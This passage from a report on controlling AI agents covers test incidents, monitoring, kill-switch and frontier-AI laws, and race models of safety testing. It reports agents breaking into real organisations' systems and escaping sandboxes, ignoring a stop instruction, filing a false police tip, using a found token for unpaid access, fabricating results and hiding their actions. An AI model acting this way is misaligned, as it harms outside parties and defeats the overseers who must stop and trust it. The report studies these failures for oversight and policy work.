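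OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations, three in total. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet* reports that Anthropic later found a fourth incident, and that all four occurred in tests built by the same outside partner.

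In October Anthropic reported less serious incidents outside cybersecurity testing. It had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model submitted a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, falsely suggesting that the sender had seen someone near the scene. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

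Another of these cases is closer to the stop-signal example. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic told Haiku to stop before a form's final submission, but that the model submitted it several times because it expected one more confirmation page. An agent that accepts an instruction to stop can still break it by misjudging where to stop. Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations in response to its findings.

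In each case, the testers learned what their agents were doing only after a delay:

| Incident | Began | Testers found out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 8 July, when agents reached the internet | 20 July | 12 days |
| AISI's exercise | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days |
| Earliest break-in by a Claude model | April | 24 July | About 3 months |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |

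With delays like these, a company could finish a release review before learning what its models did in the tests the review relied on.

### Why realistic tests are dangerous

Testers switch off safeguards because safeguards hide the behavior the testers want to measure. After the incident, OpenAI found that its production instructions and software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym. Suppose an agent compromises an outside system in one run in 50 without safeguards and one in 5,000 with them. In 1,000 runs, a tester who leaves the safeguards off will see about 20 attacks, while one who leaves them on has an 82% chance of seeing none. The first tester learns much more about the model but has to contain the attacks.

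Internet access involves a similar trade-off. The institute allowed it because a human attacker would have it and because the agents needed to download tools. Without internet access, a model might fail for lack of a tool, and the developer might wrongly conclude that it couldn't carry out the attack. Recorded web pages and simulated tools reduce the danger, but they may also make it easier for the model to recognise the test, and they don't always keep the agent away from real systems. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident.

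Telling a model that everything around it is simulated can make matters worse if this is false. Anthropic's models behaved differently when they found signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing malicious code on the real internet would be wrong, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model eventually stopped. In July, Anthropic regarded the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In a later assessment, it called the models' actions misaligned, though confined to the assigned exercise. Mythos 5 had still taken offensive actions when Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real.

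Testers could state the permitted targets explicitly. This greatly reduced violations when the institute later tried it with GPT-6 Astra, but a test that states them can't show what the model does when an operator forgets to, as Anthropic did with the police form.

This dilemma is most severe for tests of hacking ability. A developer can test whether a coding agent obeys the stop signal by giving it invented customer records and running it on a network with no outside connection, with all the necessary software copied in beforehand. The developer can also test whether the agent would use a password it happens to find by planting one that opens only a convincing decoy.

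### Isolation, stopping rules and earlier review

The first remedy is better isolation. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before the incident, but the shared service inside it had unknown flaws. High-risk agents now have to run in separate virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, so a single flaw should not be enough to let them out unless both layers share it.

OpenAI has also changed its rules for stopping a test. In June, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Now, when a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting the activity, so 700 agents could keep working for up to an hour before the pause. A pause within an hour would have been soon enough to protect Hugging Face, since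 the agents took about three days to get from the internet into its servers. But a coding agent can delete a table in two minutes, so a system has to block that kind of action before it happens. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic's new blocking tools stopped every case it reported in October, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards*. Both results are encouraging, but the companies already knew what these incidents looked like, and OpenAI had used that knowledge to improve its monitors. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the tools would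 catch a new kind of failure.

The remaining proposal is to review models earlier. Besides pausing some of its training, OpenAI plans to evaluate alignment throughout a model's life, including for models it uses only internally, and to set thresholds for intervening during training. Its re-examination of one of the training runs behind the research model supports starting that early. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common as training went on, and some had earned rewards, so a review after training would have come after the behavior was established.

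The tests that provide evidence for an early review can also go wrong. A cautious developer could start by giving a few isolated agents tasks that it knows are solvable, and add more agents or widen access only after someone has read the records. Solvability matters because 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no model had solved. OpenAI is also training its models to report a broken task or stop safely, whereas previously they might have earned a reward for finding a way around it.

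### Models at work inside the company

Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model for its own work, carries risks that a sandbox test doesn't. A model that writes the company's code needs access to that code, and often to passwords and computing clusters. As it does more of this work, people can check less of it line by line. If the coding agent maintains the permission gate, for example, it could introduce a fault into the program that is supposed to stop it. A proof that the gate works covers only the verified version, so the company would have to prove each new version before using it and keep the agent from installing one itself.

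A model that does research can also affect products without being released, for instance by producing training data for a later model. A release check on the later model would not necessarily cover the model that helped make it.

According to The Decoder, METR's study of internal agents at four companies documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents escaped from sandboxes or fabricated results, and some tried to hide what they had done. One of the cases that Anthropic reported in October also came from ordinary internal use. While a researcher was working with Mythos 5, the model used an access token from a state agency's public dashboard to query a paid database without paying.

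Outsiders learn little about these failures unless a company tells them. Hugging Face noticed that it was under attack, but the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not, and the Philadelphia police did not know that an AI model had sent the tip. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. They could cite the Hugging Face incident in the bill because OpenAI had disclosed its part two days earlier.

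Invited investigators see more, within limits that the company sets. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could redact non-public information. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards were adequate and whether the planned remedies would work. The investigators stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their drafting decisions.

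They also had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse most of it. They noticed no deliberate deception but could not rule it out. They could not access the main research model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident, and OpenAI redacted some of what they wrote about how it had trained and used that model.

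## Legal requirements to show control before release

Wijk and colleagues could investigate OpenAI's agents because OpenAI invited them, and METR can examine Anthropic's models only while Anthropic lets it. A law could make such access compulsory. Existing laws and proposals fall into four kinds, based on what they require of a developer: disclosing its tests, letting others test the system, keeping the ability to shut it down, or proving it safe before release. As of December 2026, no law in force in the United States, the European Union or China sets a maximum rate at which an AI agent may fail to stop when told to.

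### Disclosing the tests

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and most heavily to those with revenue above $500 million a year. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also send a state office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The catastrophic risks include a model evading its developer's control and killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage.

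The developer chooses both the test and the pass mark. Suppose it commits in its framework to send a coding agent 100 stop signals and allow up to two failures. It could comply with the law by running that test and reporting the result honestly, even though a 2% failure rate is 20,000 times the stop-signal target. It would break the law by lying about the result or departing from the framework, but not merely by releasing an agent that often fails to stop when signaled.

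New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS's comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules, reports that legislators in both states wrote mandatory outside evaluation into their bills and then removed it, so developers need only state whether they used outside evaluators. The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws by executive action, but Congress has passed no statute that does so, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

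The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI addresses control more directly. It lists loss of control among four risks that signatories must always assess, and defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Signatories set their own limit on acceptable risk in advance, report their assessments to the EU's AI Office, and commit not to proceed with a model that exceeds that limit. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act requires all providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce such risks, whether or not they sign. In May 2026 OpenAI published a single governance framework to address both the Code and SB 53, which suggests that their requirements are similar in practice.

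### Letting others test

Illinois has approved SB 315, a law that requires outside audits, but outside testing is voluntary at the federal level. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier version allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for classified tests of a model's hacking ability and does not authorise compulsory licensing. A coding agent could therefore complete the process without anyone testing whether it responds to a stop signal.

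The administration finalised its testing framework by the start of August but kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or disclose who took part, though OpenAI said it had submitted Astra. The order sets no penalty for a bad result. However, in June the government used export controls to block foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, which showed that it could stop a model by other means.

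De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, reports that Anthropic's frontier models were then shut down for nineteen days. De Mooy accepts that governments may reasonably review such models before release, but objects that outsiders cannot tell what triggers a review. Export rules for encryption offer a better precedent, because officials published the key lengths that made a product subject to control and kept only their assessment methods secret. For the stop signal, an agency could likewise publish the maximum failure rate it allows and keep the test scenarios secret, which would also make it harder for developers to train a model on the test.

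The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July, would require outside review. Large developers would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow their own framework. Verification organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would also assess companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A verifier could lose its licence if it passed a model that proved unacceptably risky, unless it had warned of the problem and recommended an adequate remedy.

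The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. This standard is looser than it sounds, because a model with $20 billion in anticipated benefits and a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster could pass. The expected loss would be only $10 billion. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill's co-sponsor Lori Trahan is having it rewritten so that it would not override stricter state laws.

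Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposes a stronger regime for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. They would publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator with access to the unredacted report and the most capable models would publish a review of it.

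In an accompanying essay, the company's chief executive, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares this to the work of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Amodei wants the government to have the power to block or reverse a release. The framework presents that power as an option for legislators and lists four grounds for using it:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports or evaluation.
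- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines or a ban on further releases until the developer corrects the problem. In extreme cases it could restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, legislators could require the agency to go through the courts and forbid it to act on its own view of the risk.

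Anthropic's proposal is weaker than aircraft certification in one important way. An aircraft maker must show that its design meets the standard, whereas under Anthropic's last ground somebody must find that the model is dangerous, so an inconclusive evaluation would not block a release on that ground. METR's October review neither found a high risk nor ruled out misalignment, so it would probably not have met this ground, though METR's limited access to the evidence might have met the ground on time and access. Anthropic's proposal is still much stronger than OpenAI's, under which the evaluator cannot block deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

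### Keeping the ability to shut a system down

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran revived the idea in Congress in July 2026, when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act after the Hugging Face incident.

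The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, if a company offers them through a hosted service or similar means and earns at least $500 million a year from them. The company would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model running, cut off its users and shut it down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to use that ability, and an appeal to the Secretary would not suspend the order.

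For the coding agent, this means the company would have to be able to stop the agent's process. It could do so by switching off its servers, even if the agent ignored every message telling it to stop. The bill also doesn't require the company to demonstrate a shutdown before release. Officials would inspect its work after it had carried out an order. A technical defect would not be a violation if the company fixed it within 30 days of discovering it. A lapse like OpenAI's in July, when it overlooked a running version of its research model, might therefore bring no penalty under the bill.

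Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* points out that the Hugging Face attack might not have counted as an incident under the bill, because the definition excludes behaviour during red-teaming or other structured testing. The red-teaming exclusion arguably wouldn't apply, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so that exclusion might still cover the attack. Models with downloadable weights raise a different problem, because developers can't switch off copies on other people's computers. A company that only published weights might also fall outside the bill.

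In September Senator John Kennedy tried to pass a similar bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, by unanimous consent. Senator Rand Paul objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions (News, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). His objection is reasonable against a broad mandate, but the House bill's thresholds would exclude most such software. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus as of 4 December about which proposals could become law. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before the new Congress begins in January.

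### Proving safety before release

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems come closest to a general requirement to prove that a system is controllable before release. They cover uses such as hiring, credit scoring and the operation of critical infrastructure. Before selling a system for one of these uses, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements. One requirement is human oversight, including the ability to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

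However, most providers will do the assessment themselves, and the Act gives no figure for how reliably the button must work. A general coding agent falls outside these rules unless its provider intends it for a listed use. In July 2026 an amendment postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

China already requires some AI services to be cleared before launch, mainly to control content. Under interim measures from 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. Under the accompanying standard, at least 90% of the answers to a random sample of test questions must be acceptable. The questions deal mostly with prohibited or discriminatory content, so a service could pass without any evidence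 about whether people can stop it.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also recommends that operators keep the means for humans to take over AI systems, roll them back and shut them down. Of the 24 countries assessed, fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for limiting AI systems' permissions and controlling deployment.

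The strictest detailed proposal is the Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025). Its requirements depend on how many of three traits a system has to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system with one trait would need a safety audit. For a system with two, the developer would have to show a national authority that the risk of major harm is below a set level. A system with all three would need formal verification that it is controllable, including proof that it will never resist being turned off. Training runs above 10²⁷ operations would be illegal until countries agreed to lift the limit.

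The institute counted OpenAI's o3 as general and intelligent. A coding agent that is at least as capable and works for hours without supervision is also autonomous, so it would need the formal proof. Nobody can prove that a frontier model will obey an order to stop, so the rule would ban such agents for now unless regulators accepted a proof about the permission gate instead. Like Tegmark and Omohundro, the institute expects verifiable programs to replace neural networks. If they don't, the proposal would probably amount to a long ban rather than a safety standard.

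The institute's proposal would also require developers to register some systems, or get a safety plan approved, before training them. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* defends this timing by arguing that a dangerous model can leak or be stolen before its release. The Hugging Face incident is a better argument than any the centre had when it wrote, because OpenAI never planned to release the model behind most of the attack.

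Two other efforts seek to stop development itself. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to keep operating when a person tries to shut the system down. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued five AI developers in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders.

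| Rule | Who must show what to whom | If the developer fails | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Disclose** | | | |
| SB 53 | Developers publish their framework and test results, and report incidents to California | Up to $1 million per violation | In force |
| RAISE Act | Much the same, for New York | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | Takes effect January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories report risk assessments to the AI Office | Fines of up to 3% of turnover, or withdrawal of the model, under the AI Act | In use, signing voluntary |
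| **Let others test** | | | |
| Executive Order 14409 | Developers may give federal agencies access | Nothing stated | In use, criteria secret |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers open their safeguards to auditors and licensed verifiers | Penalties; suspension if catastrophe is imminent | Bill under revision |
| Anthropic's proposal | Developers give an evaluator their unredacted risk report | Fines or a ban on further releases | Proposal |
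| **Be able to shut down** | | | |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies confirm to Homeland Security that they have carried out an order | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order | Bill |
| **Prove safety first** | | | |
| EU high-risk rules | Providers document that the system meets the Act, usually by self-assessment | No lawful sale; fines | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| China's 2023 measures | Providers show regulators that content is acceptable | No public launch | In force |
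| Future of Life Institute tiers | Developers show a national authority a risk bound or a formal proof | No deployment | Proposal |

### How far the comparison with aircraft and drugs holds

Aviation and drug regulators can refuse approval without seeming arbitrary because they have agreed on what counts as failure and have ways to measure it. Engineers can define an engine shutdown and count how many occur over millions of flight hours. A drug company names the outcome it will measure before a trial begins, then compares patients who receive the drug with those who don't.

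Researchers have no such agreement about AI control. ControlBench counts continuing to plan after a stop signal as a failure, while Biyani and colleagues recorded whether the model's next action was to stop. An agent that plans one more step and then halts could fail the first test and pass the second. Unlike an aircraft engine's result, an agent's score may also depend on whether it recognises that it is being tested.

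The Future of Life Institute overstates how exact safety requirements are in older industries. It writes that American nuclear plants must show an annual meltdown risk below one in a million, but the US regulator's usual benchmark for damage to a reactor core is about one in 10,000 a year. Analysts calculate that risk from the failure rates of components because meltdowns are too rare for it to be measured directly. Drug regulators have no single limit for side effects and accept much worse ones from a cancer treatment than from a headache pill. This is closer to the FRONTIER Act's weighing of benefits against risks than to a fixed threshold.

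Aviation rules are a good precedent for the permission gate, because a developer could document and test a short program as thoroughly as regulators require for critical flight software, but could not do so for a model's weights. Drug approval is a better precedent for the model itself, because regulators sometimes approve a drug on trial results when nobody fully understands how it works. Even a large trial can miss a rare side effect, so regulators keep monitoring the drug after approval and can withdraw it. The power to reverse a release, which Amodei proposes, would serve the same purpose. But a drug remains the same molecule for decades, and Amodei puts the usual approval process at seven to eight years. AI developers replace their models within months and have to gather much of the evidence again each time.

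Regulation can begin before criteria are agreed. The United States began certifying aircraft in the 1920s, long before anyone could calculate a one-in-a-billion failure probability, and required drug makers to show safety in 1938, after a medicine killed more than 100 people. Reliable failure rates came partly from the inspections and accident reports that regulation made compulsory. This history supports requiring incident reports and outside testing now. It gives less support to a numerical limit for releasing AI agents, because regulators could not yet measure compliance well enough to enforce the limit fairly.

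### The burden of proof

While evidence about control is weak, whether a system can be released will often depend on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a coding agent has obeyed the stop signal in all 3,000 independent trials. Its true failure rate could still be anywhere from zero to 1 in 1,000. The company may release the agent if regulators must show that it is unsafe before they can block it, but not if the company must first show that it fails at most once in a million tasks.

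The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may impose measures that prove unnecessary or ineffective, while governments that wait for strong evidence may leave people unprotected when a risk arrives suddenly. The older Collingridge dilemma describes another risk of waiting. A technology is easiest to change while its effects are still hard to foresee, and by the time they are clear, it may be too entrenched to change easily.

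Amodei used to think these dilemmas favoured disclosure. Anthropic had found that with a fixed list of safety requirements, it could spend 95% of its compliance effort on unimportant matters and still miss some of the largest risks. A company can also revise its own list far more easily than a legislature can amend a statute. By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules. But the main evidence was Mythos's skill at hacking, which supported a rule about cyberattacks better than one about control. He wrote only that serious risks from AI autonomy "may not be far behind". The attack on Hugging Face a month later considerably strengthened the case for rules about control.

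A reasonable compromise would be to make the burden of proof depend on whether people can undo the harm, as Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's recommendation implies. After ordinary tests, a company could release an agent that works on backed-up data and correct its faults later. Before releasing an agent that could destroy the only copy of a hospital's records, the company would have to prove that people can stop it in time.

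Critics also question the motives behind such rules. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, has accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that would hurt start-ups. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, has also said that such rules protect the leading firms. The concern is plausible because testing has fixed costs. At a dollar a trial, the three million trials needed for the stop-signal target would cost $3 million, more than half the revenue of a company that takes in $5 million.

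Defenders reply that most of these proposals exempt small companies. For a developer at Anthropic's $500 million revenue threshold, the same test would cost 0.6% of revenue. The leading firms also disagree with one another. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI favoured the first draft of the voluntary testing order, while Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg led the push against it. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes a post in which Trump wrote that strong rules would drive the industry's leaders "into oblivion and bankruptcy". This conflicts with Sacks's objection that regulation would entrench those companies, since the same rules could hardly do both.

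Favouritism is a more convincing charge against secret rules than against published thresholds. In August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that smaller developers were unhappy with the confidential federal framework. A large company that helped negotiate a test knows what the government expects, while a newcomer may have to guess.

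## Competition and the time given to testing

As long as no law sets a minimum amount of testing, each developer decides how long to test, and its rivals' schedules affect the decision. Suppose two companies are about to sell similar coding agents. Three million stop-signal trials take about six days with 10,000 copies running, so if a company has to retrain its agent four times and restart the trials each time, the trials alone take a month. A customer who tries both agents for a week can't tell a failure rate of one in a thousand from one in a million. A company that tests for a month therefore has little to show customers for it, and its rival can sign them up in the meantime. Each company might prefer that both of them test, but neither wants to be the only one that does.

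### A race between two companies

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem mathematically. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI system. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

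A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose company A has a capability of 0.8 and company B has 0.5, both know this, and enmity is 1. If A takes full precautions, its score is −0.2. B can beat that by setting its safety just below 0.7, which gives it nearly a 70% chance of success, whereas it values losing to A at zero. A responds by lowering its own safety, and the two keep undercutting each other until A's safety reaches 0.3. B could then match A's score of 0.5 only by dropping all precautions, which would guarantee a disaster, so A wins with a 70% chance of causing one.

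More generally, let Δ be A's lead, *s* A's safety level and *e* the enmity between the companies. B gets *s*(1 − *e*) by letting A win and about *s* − Δ by undercutting, so it stays out only if *s* is at most Δ/*e*. The most safety A can choose and still win therefore depends on its lead and the enmity, not on how capable the companies are. If enmity in the example fell to 0.5, A could raise its safety to 0.6, and the risk would drop to 40%. If A's lead shrank to 0.1 at full enmity, the risk would rise to 90%.

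### More rivals and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each of the *n* teams weighs two effects. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. The cut also adds ε to the risk in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at *s* = µ/(*en*), or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. With µ = 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

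| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every case shown. More surprisingly, giving teams information about capabilities also raises it. Teams without that information take the same precautions however large the gap between them is. Once they know the gap, the winner takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, and two capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1 differ by only a third on average.

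The risk falls as µ rises, because cutting corners then gains a team little compared with skill. As an exception to the result about rivals, extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a large field seldom has a weak winner.

### Where real companies differ from the model

The model assumes that the race ends once, with one winner. Frontier companies replace their AI models every few months, so a company that is behind in September can lead in November. Falling a month behind means losing revenue and staff, but the company can still recover. That weakens the incentive to cut testing, unless an early lead could become permanent. Luisa Rodriguez, in a podcast episode that argues for slowing down, thinks it could. Today a company that pauses for a month falls about a month behind. If a rival had automated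 all of its AI research, its agents might do several months' worth of work in that time and speed up as they went. The model's assumption of a single winner would then be much more accurate.

The assumption that a team can cut corners without losing anything before the race ends is also weak. OpenAI lost weeks of training because of the attack on Hugging Face, and it added monitoring that needs an estimated 20% more computing for the activity it covers. Suppose skipping a test saves two weeks but creates a 20% chance of an accident that stops work for ten weeks. The expected loss is also two weeks, so skipping the test saves no time on average. The risk of such delays gives companies a selfish reason to look for failures that would soon come to light. It gives them much less reason to look for failures so rare that they would probably appear only after release, or so large that other people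 would bear most of the harm.

The model also treats precautions purely as a disadvantage. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that they can help a company recruit. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top, but concedes that it works best for the leading company and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into a race to develop AI as well as a race to improve safety, which is not worth it if the best safety practices are still inadequate.

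Researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute have built a two-player model in which the harm from losing control can exceed the benefit of winning. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four outcomes: both players pause, both race, both would like to pause but fear that the other won't, or the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. The laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but not when it merely has fewer chips. Agreement is hardest when the players think the winner takes everything, so how leaders talk about the prize affects the chance of agreement, whether or not they are right.

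### OpenAI's pauses and releases

Rodriguez reports that OpenAI updated its safety framework in 2025 to allow weaker requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Among other conditions, OpenAI must announce the change publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The clause makes some sense, because OpenAI's caution doesn't protect anyone from a danger that a rival's product already poses. But if every company had such a clause, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them.

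In August 2026 OpenAI unilaterally slowed its AI development. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might cross the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* reports that OpenAI gave no date for resuming the suspended work. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had acted independently but the whole industry needed shared safety standards.

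OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, at first to a limited set of users, while the largest run reportedly remained on hold. By then Apollo Research had said that its tests could not settle whether Astra was aligned, partly because it had so little time. OpenAI had other evidence, such as the replay of its employees' coding tasks, so Rodriguez goes a little too far in citing the release as proof that companies won't slow down by themselves. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, adds that Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before OpenAI used it more widely inside the company. Still, OpenAI didn't take more time, which would have helped with at least one of Apollo's two problems.

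Later that month OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. The race model does not account for a company that finishes a model and then withholds it while rivals are close behind. OpenAI may also have had a commercial motive, because an agent that deceives its users is a worse product. Withholding the model also set OpenAI back little, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

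In all three cases, OpenAI responded more strongly to evidence of danger than to a lack of evidence of safety. An attack and a failed test each caused a delay, but an inconclusive test did not. A developer that follows this rule has little reason to pay for better tests, because a test that finds nothing, for whatever reason, never delays a release.

### The call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Amodei gave two reasons: AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer because it increasingly helped to build its successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a large group of misaligned agents could do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over much of the internet. Amodei opposed a halt, but asked that companies take enough time to align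 and safeguard each model and that outsiders confirm they have done so.

The plan has three steps: evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments, especially China's. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately but made no similar commitment to slow down on its own.

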